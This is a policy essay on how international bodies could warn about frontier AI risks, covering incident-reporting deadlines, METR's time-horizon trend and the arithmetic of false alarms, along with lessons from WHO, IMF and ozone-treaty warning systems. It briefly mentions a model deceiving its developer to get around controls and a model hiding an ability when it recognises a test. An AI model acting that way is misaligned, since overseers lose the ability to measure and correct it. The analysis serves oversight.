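Some developers now have a legal duty to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must inform the AI Office of serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, specifies the deadline in days. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its own reporting deadlines for frontier developers.

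| Rule | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |
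| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

(A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.) The UN Panel also mentions a separate EU duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The Act generally allows 15 days to report these incidents to national authorities, but less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure.

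All these deadlines run from the moment the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. They speed up reporting after an incident is detected but don't help detect it. In the waterworks example, the code's two-day limit would apply once an attack in July had stopped the water. The testers' discovery in March would belong in a safety report and would not count as an incident, because no one had been harmed yet.

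The two sets of rules also differ on which incidents developers must report. The code requires them to report a serious theft of weights to Brussels even if no one is harmed, whereas SB 53 requires a report to California only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The law also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries give one government some information about models that outsiders cannot test.

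The AI Office serves 27 countries, so a report to it reaches a kind of international institution. But neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires anyone to pass reports on to the UN Panel, the Safety Report team or the OECD. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and, from 2027, will produce annual anonymised summaries that do not name the companies. An international body might therefore wait about a year to learn of an incident that the developer reported within 15 days.

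Few other countries have anything comparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Near misses deserve more attention than the rules give them, since they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices in designing a reporting system. These include how close to actual harm an event must come to be reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether the person reporting can stay anonymous. A compulsory system needs a fairly high threshold, or the authority will get more trivial reports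 than it can handle. A voluntary channel can cover events below that threshold if people trust the channel enough to use it.

### The OECD's monitor and other databases

Where no duty applies, international bodies depend largely on the press. The OECD's public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers harm that has occurred and events that could have led to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, so that fifty articles about one forged video don't count as fifty incidents. The monitor then selects the events that involve AI incidents or hazards. Software sorts these by country, sector, severity, type of harm and the people affected, according to an OECD account of the system.

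Anyone, including the UN Panel, can consult the monitor immediately, and it works in close to real time. But it can only contain what reputable news outlets have covered. It won't include a dangerous ability that a developer discovers and keeps secret, or a failure in a country where no reporter covers AI.

News coverage also rises and falls for reasons other than the amount of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and finds that some are growing as a share of coverage, some are shrinking, and others come and go. A theme that shrinks may have become less dangerous, or reporters may have lost interest in it. The monitor is much better evidence that a kind of harm exists than of how common it is.

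The independent AI Incident Database has a similar bias. A research assistant gathered part of its first large collection by opening relevant links from the first three pages of Google results. Its guidance to users is to treat the contents as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all incidents known within the industry.

The OECD developed a common reporting framework to make reports from different countries comparable. It collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including the monitor and a portal on product recalls, and cut them to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The others cover details such as the harm, the economic sector and the AI model. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* leaves each country free to decide how to respond under its own policies. The framework is in effect a standard form that would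 make a shared warning easier to assemble, but adoption alone does not require companies to fill it in or countries to send the results to the OECD.

### Usage data and expert judgement

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and records of what they ask could reveal a new kind of misuse before the press reports it. Developers hold these records, and an international body sees only the anonymised totals they choose to publish, when they choose to publish them. The UN Panel notes that companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so one company's figures may not be comparable with another's. Totals can also hide rare but serious cases, such as a single user trying to build a weapon.

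When anyone can download a model's weights, even the developer may have no data on how the model is used. A person can run it on a private computer, and nobody else will know what it is doing. Usage data therefore miss the models that developers control least.

An international body can commission expert judgement without a company's permission. In the structured form, the organisers ask many experts the same precise questions separately, request probabilities or other numbers, and combine the answers. This can take weeks rather than months and can cover dangers for which there are no tests or incidents. Research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the second Safety Report shows that the reviews are already open to this kind of evidence.

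Surveys of outside experts are limited because these experts mostly know what the public knows. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People notice these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't prove that experts always underestimate AI. But they suggest that surveying outsiders is a poor substitute for data that a company already has.

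### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A detailed account of a dangerous ability, or of a weakness in a model's safeguards, could help someone exploit it. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company has an obvious commercial interest in withholding such information, but anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast also has a safety reason to keep the fastest laboratory's methods from spreading to others.

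A warning is harder to judge without its evidence. In METR's case, the public must rely on METR's judgement more than its evaluators would like. An international panel is in a harder position, because its authority depends on readers being able to check its sources. It could repeat METR's conclusion, but a government that disliked the conclusion could object that the best evidence for it was missing, and the panel would be unable to rebut the objection.

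Both of the developers' reasons are stronger against publication than against disclosure in confidence. Parliamentary committees and UN secretariats do not build AI models. Information does become harder to keep confidential as more people see it, and Anthropic's secrets would be difficult to protect on a panel of 40 experts from nearly as many countries, four of whom work for large US technology companies. This supports limiting access to a small group of cleared readers, but it is a weak reason to withhold the evidence from every public body.

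Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company declined on 4 December 2026, saying that publication could speed up other developers. In a letter that day about *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

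## How often must a review look, and when should it issue a warning?

Even with full access to the companies' evidence, an international body would have to choose how often to publish and how sure to be before issuing a warning. AI may change a great deal between reports if the body publishes rarely, and most of its warnings may be wrong if it issues them on weak evidence.

### How a report goes out of date

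Three quantities determine how far a report falls behind. T is the interval between reports. L is the time from the evidence cut-off, when the writers stop adding evidence, to publication. The doubling time, d, is how long a capability takes to double.

On publication day, the newest evidence in a report is already L months old. When the next report replaces it T months later, that evidence is L + T months old. A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2<sup>(L+T)/d</sup> in that time.

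The UN Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. With a two-month lag, a yearly report's evidence is 14 months old by the time the next report appears. In that time, task length would grow fourfold if it doubled every seven months, and roughly elevenfold if it doubled every four.

| Schedule | T (months) | L (months) | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
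|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report | 12 | 2 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| UN Panel, 2026 to 2027 | 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Half-yearly report | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Quarterly report | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used benchmark data up to April or May 2026. It published its report on 1 July, and the next is due in May 2027, so L is about two months and T is about ten.

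The formula also gives the longest acceptable interval between reports, T. If governments can accept a report that is behind by at most a factor of two, T must be no longer than d − L. With a one-month lag, they would need a report every three months at the faster rate and every six at the slower one. A yearly report with a two-month lag would be frequent enough only if the capability took at least 14 months to double.

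Cutting a month from drafting helps as much at the end of the cycle as cutting a month from the interval between reports, and it also makes the report fresher on the day it comes out. No publication schedule can remove L. A body that published every week using two-month-old evidence would still be behind by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

Suppose testers find that a model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as taking over a city's water pumps would require. That capability is two doublings away. If the doubling time d is seven months, a model reaches it 14 months after the evidence cut-off, just as the next yearly report appears. If d is four months, a model reaches it after eight months, and governments that rely on the yearly report face the danger for six months before they read about it.

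### How METR measures task length

The Panel's range matches METR's figures. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reported that the best models' *time horizon*, METR's term for the length of task they could do, had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method in detail. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, typically with about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks this produced no usable time, so METR used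 an expert's estimate.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

α reflects how able the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its performance drops as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is zero at that point, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the horizon is about four minutes.

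The doubling time depends on which years one includes. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, a yearly report with a two-month lag would fall behind by a factor of more than 25.

Estimates for the newest models are much less certain than those for older ones. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR last added a point to the plot in May.

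On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 15 between yearly reports. The best-known measure of the pace of AI had gone about six months without a new data point.

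The formula needs only the doubling time, which is more robust than METR's estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

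### Why task length is not danger

A longer time horizon is easy to misread. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters report, said that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months. The Panel had written only about certain software tasks in one study. In January, a main author of the original work wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

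The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster. It also applies to self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, and real work is messier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

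Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He compares projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. The comparison converts scores on a general index into task lengths, which may exaggerate the gap. But if Naam is right about the slower growth, d is longer for real work and a yearly report is less out of date than the table suggests.

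Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An elevenfold increase in task length might be a large or small step in difficulty, depending on where it starts.

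Danger doesn't depend only on how long a task takes. Forging a voice takes very little time but can do serious harm, while a week spent tidying up a company's code harms nobody. Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer. If a model succeeds at a break-in one time in ten, a criminal who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The damage from an attack on a waterworks also depends on whether its pumps are connected to the network, which no test of the model can measure.

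The formula therefore works best as a measure of how much a report may be missing. Finding out whether the missing part is dangerous requires testing for the danger itself.

AI may be of limited help in designing new tests for now. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this pattern holds, AI will get faster at tasks that are easy to check, while people will still have to invent the tests that would reveal a new danger.

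### How the arithmetic compares with real cases

According to METR's January note, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure. The formula predicts growth by a factor of 2.4 with a seven-month doubling time and 4.8 with a four-month one, so actual progress was faster than either prediction.

Experts who followed the trend closely also fell behind. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, having already raised the figure to allow for faster progress. Seven weeks later, after a single model release had raised the best estimate of the longest time horizon from about five hours to about twelve, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast felt much too conservative. The interval around the new estimate is wide, so some of the jump may have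 been noise, but Cotra still concluded that the forecast had been too low.

The UN Panel's July report shows the same effect on a knowledge test, Humanity's Last Exam, for which it gave a best score of 45%. In November, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The share of wrong answers had fallen from 55% to about 26%, and the Panel's next annual report was still six months away. Some of the gain may come from the tools, since the Panel took its figure from a collection of published scores that may have been measured under different conditions. But scores were clearly rising, since Bengio and colleagues put the best at only about 25% in October 2025.

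The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks are closer to a measure of danger. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both of these OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. (The networks had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.)

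Over those eight months, attacks on the harder network went from never succeeding to succeeding every time, although the formula gives growth by a factor of only about two to four. A yearly report with an April cut-off would have included the failures but missed the later successes.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI may also be shortening its own doubling time, d. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. Halving d squares the growth factor over the same interval, so a report that used to fall behind by a factor of four would fall behind by a factor of 16. A fixed interval that is adequate this year may be too long next year, and a review body should recalculate the interval whenever it gets a new estimate of d.

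### Why most warnings could be false

A body that reviews more often examines more signals, most of which will probably be harmless. Suppose that 1 signal in 100 points to a real danger, and that the body flags 90% of those signals and 5% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 signals, 100 are real, and the body flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged signals, or about 15%, are real. The test is fairly good, but harmless signals are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

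Nobody knows what share of frontier AI signals are real, and that share strongly affects how often a warning is right. When the same test flags a signal, it is right about half the time if 1 signal in 20 is real, but less than 2% of the time if only 1 in 1,000 is.

The body would gain little by making its test more sensitive. Even if the test caught all 100 real dangers, only 17% of the signals it flagged would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, while still missing 10 of the dangers, would raise that share to 48%. Adding a second test with the same error rates as the current one would raise it to 77% among signals flagged by both tests, provided the tests made their mistakes independently. However, the body would then miss 19 of the 100 real dangers instead of 10.

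The second test has to be of a different kind, because a model that can tell it is being tested may hide an ability both times, and two tests with the same broken scorer will produce the same error.

### When to act on a weak warning

A 15% chance of danger can justify a precaution. Let K be the cost of the precaution, p the probability that the danger is real, and H the harm the precaution would avert if it is. Taking the precaution costs K whether or not the danger is real, while doing nothing results in an average harm of p × H. The precaution is therefore worth taking whenever p is greater than K/H.

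Suppose taking the city's water pumps off the network until engineers fix the weakness costs €1 million and would avert €20 million of damage. K/H is then 5%, so a 15% warning is more than enough to justify the precaution. If the precaution would avert only €5 million of damage, K/H is 20% and the city should wait for better evidence.

This is why a warning should come with a probability. A city might reasonably check its logs at a 2% risk but shut the pumps down only at 30%. The UN Panel can estimate p, and perhaps H, but governments face different costs, so each has to work out K for itself.

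In the same example, waiting for the second test is worthwhile if the delay does no harm. If all 585 flagged signals concerned cities in this position and they all acted at once, they would spend €585 million and avert €1,800 million of damage, a net gain of €1,215 million. If they waited for the second test, only 106 would act, spending €106 million and averting €1,620 million of damage, a net gain of about €1,510 million.

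But a late precaution usually averts less damage. If waiting reduces the damage averted in each city from €20 million to €15 million, the net gain falls to about €1,110 million, and the cities would have done better to act at once. The break-even point in this example is a little over €16 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than about a fifth of the benefit. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so waiting for a second test of that length will often be worthwhile, but waiting for the next annual report seldom will be.

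#### The price of crying wolf

False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning. Let C be the cost, in the same currency, of the credibility lost with each false alarm. A warning is then worth issuing only if p is greater than (K + C)/(H + C). With the original figures for the waterworks, a warning at p = 15% stops being worthwhile once C exceeds about €2.5 million. A body can also lose credibility by staying silent, and one that says nothing before a disaster may lose more than one that warns too often.

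A wrong warning is especially damaging to a new body that has no record of correct ones. If each warning has a 15% chance of being right, there is a 61% chance that the first three will all be wrong. The UN Panel could issue all three before the General Assembly reviews it. That possibility gives its members a reason to stay silent even when a warning is justified.

Stating the probability with each warning should reduce the damage from false alarms, since a warning of a 15% risk isn't strictly a mistake if nothing happens. Ministers and newspapers may still see it as one.

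### What faster publication loses

Given time, other people can find errors. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at about 138 minutes. In January 2026, using new tasks, it raised that estimate by 55% to 214 minutes and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis came out in October 2026, 19 months after the original plot.

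These corrections are large, but a review has to weigh them against the pace of change. With a doubling time of four months, a capability grows by 55% in about two and a half months. A body that delayed a figure for a year to remove an error of that size would publish a much less accurate one. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend, so a prompt report would have had the direction right even though many of its details were wrong.

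This argument works for a number that rises steadily, but it is much weaker for a claim that a new kind of danger exists, because such a claim may be false. Outside review is one form of the second test.

Speed also makes it harder to reach consensus. The Panel's annual report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, but 40 people from different fields and regions still need time to challenge one another's evidence. The report's evidence on employment, for example, was mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A quick brief based on the American study alone could have alarmed countries where nothing similar was happening.

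Countries with few experts would probably lose the most from more frequent reviews. The Panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A ministry with one or two people working on AI may comment on an annual report but is unlikely to keep up with quarterly ones. The evidence that arrives fastest also tends to come from English-language tests in rich countries.

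Some of these losses are avoidable. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first Key Update, they wrote that it kept the full report's expert input and the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It saved time by covering fewer subjects. A narrow update may miss dangers that the people choosing its subjects can't yet see. The UN Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money services and local languages, which safeguards built around other countries' habits might not catch.

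## How well have early-warning systems worked in health, finance and ozone protection?

Official evaluators or expert panels have closely examined three of the international warning systems that governments built long before they worried about AI: the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, an exercise in which the International Monetary Fund briefs finance ministers on unlikely disasters, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. WHO learned of COVID-19 quickly, but most governments did little for a month after it issued its highest alert. The finance exercise warned of a market upheaval a month before it happened, but the meeting was closed and few officials ever heard the warning. Scientists took five years to detect banned emissions of an ozone-destroying gas, but the emissions fell back within about a year of the discovery.

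### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations commit 196 countries to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Under the timetable described in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's members requested, local officials who find an urgent event must tell the national authorities immediately. Those authorities have 48 hours to assess it and, if it could become an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify WHO. A government can therefore follow the rules and still take three days to notify WHO.

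An event qualifies for notification if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of influenza qualify automatically.

The threshold is low, like the one for the EU's qualified alerts. But each government answers the questions about its own outbreak, and if it answers yes to the fourth, it admits that it could lose trade by reporting.

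WHO's director-general can then call an emergency committee of outside experts, which also hears from the affected country. The director-general considers the committee's advice, then decides whether to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, which was the highest level of alert in the Regulations until 2025.

#### Ebola in 2014

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. Laboratories identified the virus that month, and by the end of it Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working in Guinea, had publicly called the outbreak unprecedented. Detection was therefore not the main problem in the months before WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. By then the virus had killed more than 900 people in West Africa, and it eventually killed more than 11,000.

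In 2015, a panel chaired by Barbara Stocking reviewed WHO's performance. It blamed an organisational culture unsuited to emergencies and a reluctance to challenge governments. It also criticised the governments, many of which had never built the disease surveillance that the Regulations required. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, which gives countries a reason not to report future outbreaks. The panel wanted an intermediate alarm that WHO could sound before an outbreak met the conditions for a full emergency.

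#### COVID-19 in 2020

COVID-19 was detected quickly, at least once doctors in Wuhan had raised concerns. On 30 December 2019 the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown origin. WHO learned of it the next day by three routes. Its office in China noticed a public bulletin from the health commission; a monitoring system that scans open sources picked up a machine translation of a Chinese news story; and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO after seeing media reports.

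None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government, so the 24-hour duty did not produce the first signal. But the Regulations gave WHO a legal basis to demand verification, which China provided on 3 January. WHO alerted every government two days later.

Assessment was slower. Chinese experts confirmed publicly on 20 January that the virus was passing from person to person. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. The pandemic panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before the declaration.

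The panel also criticised WHO for telling governments in the meantime only that human-to-human transmission was possible. Given how respiratory infections usually spread, the panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume transmission was happening until the evidence showed otherwise.

But the longest delay came after the warning, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Most governments took concerted action only in March, after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on the 11th, though the term had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

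A rough calculation shows how much more this delay mattered than the committee's. Reported cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February, which means they were doubling about every six days. At that rate an outbreak grows by a factor of about 2.5 in eight days and by more than 100 in the 41 days between the two announcements. (The counts also depended on how many people each country tested.)

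The panel gave two reasons for the lost month. Many governments didn't appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Some countries acted on the same warning at once, a handful before they had a single confirmed case. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. Several Asian countries could use the clear chains of command they had set up after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

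The Regulations themselves contributed to the delay. The panel's interim finding described critical parts of the system as "slow, cumbersome and indecisive" (UN News, *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response*, 2021). News and genetic data travelled almost instantly, while official information went through confidentiality and verification steps suited to a disease that spreads more slowly.

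#### The amendments of 2024

WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and created a new highest level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that the conditions for this alert include a virus that threatens to spread across borders and a threat to health systems' capacity. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* adds that the amendments set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries' basic capacities, which addresses a failing that the Ebola review had identified.

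Stocking's panel had asked for a lower level of alert that could be issued earlier, but the new level is higher than the one most governments ignored in February 2020. It may help if those governments misunderstood the older term, but it will have little effect on a government that understands the warning and prefers to wait.

The way the amendments became law is more promising. They bind every country that did not reject them by a July 2025 deadline, as the South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries, explains. WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement binds no country until enough have ratified it. Counting silence as consent avoids years of waiting for parliaments, but governments can still opt out. The United States and a few others did, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty.

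### Financial crises

In late 2008, during the global banking crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked for a way to spot the next disaster. Lipsky (2010), then the IMF's second-in-command, recalled in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that danger signs had existed before the crash, but nobody had combined them into a warning that governments could act on. The G20's request led to the Early Warning Exercise, which the IMF runs with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and financial regulators. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the exercise looks twice a year at risks that are unlikely but would do severe damage.

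The exercise does not try to predict when a crisis will happen. IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) explained why in *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, which described nearly every financial crisis as a weakness that builds up over time plus an event that sets it off. In Thailand in 1997, companies had borrowed heavily abroad and finance companies had lent too much against property before falling asset prices and worsening terms of trade set off the crisis. Almost any event could have been the trigger, so it was unpredictable, but the weakness was visible beforehand and a government could have reduced it.

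An early warning is not enough if it identifies only part of a weakness. Many commentators noticed the American housing boom before 2007, but fewer understood that lightly regulated, heavily indebted investment banks could turn a fairly small problem with risky mortgages into a global crisis. Without that understanding, governments had little reason to make banks hold more capital.

#### How the IMF chooses its warnings

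*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson 2014), a study for the IMF's evaluators, describes how IMF staff rank risks. Statistical models rate each country's vulnerability, and the economists who follow that country can change the rating. In one round in 2013, the economists kept the model's rating for about two-thirds of 145 countries, raised it for half of the rest and lowered it for the other half. The staff also keep a list of global shocks and rate the likelihood of each as high, medium or low. In September 2013, they rated turbulence from tighter American monetary policy as high and an oil shock as low.

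A group from several departments proposes topics based on this work, conversations with investors and a conference call with leading academics. The group makes the final choice with the IMF's second-in-command, considering how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do, but without using a formula. The first version of the exercise also included an agreed list of key risks. The IMF and the FSB dropped the list in 2012, partly because it took a lot of work and was not always closely linked to what they finally presented.

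Robinson found that the IMF's presentations avoided the most extreme risks because staff thought discussing them was unlikely to be useful. That may be sensible for a meeting of busy ministers, but it leaves the least likely disasters out of an exercise created to examine unlikely ones. Robinson recommended finding another way to keep them in view.

#### The closed room

About 50 ministers and central bank governors hear the results at the IMF's spring and autumn meetings. Only a few designated speakers get documents in advance, and nobody takes formal minutes. Lipsky said the secrecy lets people speak frankly and prevents confusion with the IMF's main forecast. Another reason for secrecy in finance is that a public warning that a bank is about to fail can make its customers withdraw their money.

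The exercise had an early success in 2013. The US Federal Reserve was buying bonds to hold down interest rates, and investors had moved a lot of money into emerging markets in search of better returns. That February an internal IMF group of more junior economists, set up to consider what the regular exercises might miss, listed trouble from the end of the bond buying as one of 19 possible dangers. In April the ministers heard a scenario in which US long-term interest rates rose sharply, along with specific advice on reducing the risks. In May the Federal Reserve signalled that it might slow its purchases, and investors pulled money out of emerging markets, an episode known as the "taper tantrum".

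Yet officials later told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that the IMF's warnings about this episode had been neither timely nor clear. One likely reason is that the IMF's published reports for the same April meeting gave mixed messages. Its *World Economic Outlook* expected that any rise in the extra interest emerging markets pay would be limited and temporary, and that the overall effect of American tightening would be positive. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* warned that emerging markets could be vulnerable if global interest rates rose.

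Most of the senior policymakers interviewed for the 2014 evaluation didn't know the exercise's main messages, sometimes even when their minister had attended the meeting. Very few could name a policy it had influenced. Robinson mentions one central bank governor who asked staff to follow up on a risk and one finance minister who used an idea from the meeting in a speech. The IMF made little attempt to find out what anyone did afterwards.

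Five years later the audience was still small. Fewer than a third of member countries had direct access to the presentations, according to *Multilateral Surveillance*, a chapter of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2019 evaluation. More than 90% of the board members' offices that expressed a view said their governments found the exercise useful. But the IMF's board had been divided over sharing the findings more widely, according to the IMF's *The Chairman’s Summing Up* of the earlier evaluation.

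The IMF and FSB also never fully combined their work. They give separate presentations, the IMF on economies and the FSB on regulation, although Ghosh and colleagues had traced the 2008 failure partly to the gap between those subjects. Momani, Brooks and colleagues (2013) argued in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* that not fully combining the work lost much of the benefit of a joint exercise.

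The IMF has since started to warn publicly about AI. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, by the IMF's head (Georgieva, 2026), says that incidents involving frontier models could damage confidence and threaten financial stability. The companies building the largest data centres have raised their share of new investment-grade bonds from less than 1% to 10% in two years, and they invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing capacity from them. In the 2009 article's terms, the debt is the weakness, and a frightening AI incident is one of many events that could set off a crisis. The IMF can monitor the debt without access to any AI model, but it relies on others to judge how likely such an incident is.

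### The ozone layer

CFCs, synthetic gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls them. Article 6 requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Like the UN Panel, the Protocol has a standing review cycle, but its parties also have a procedure for turning the findings into law.

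The parties can use this procedure, called an *adjustment*, to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already controls. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every party six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

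The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the scientific findings grew more alarming, the parties tightened this requirement through adjustments, which don't need fresh ratification. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Progress would probably have been much slower if each change had needed ratification.

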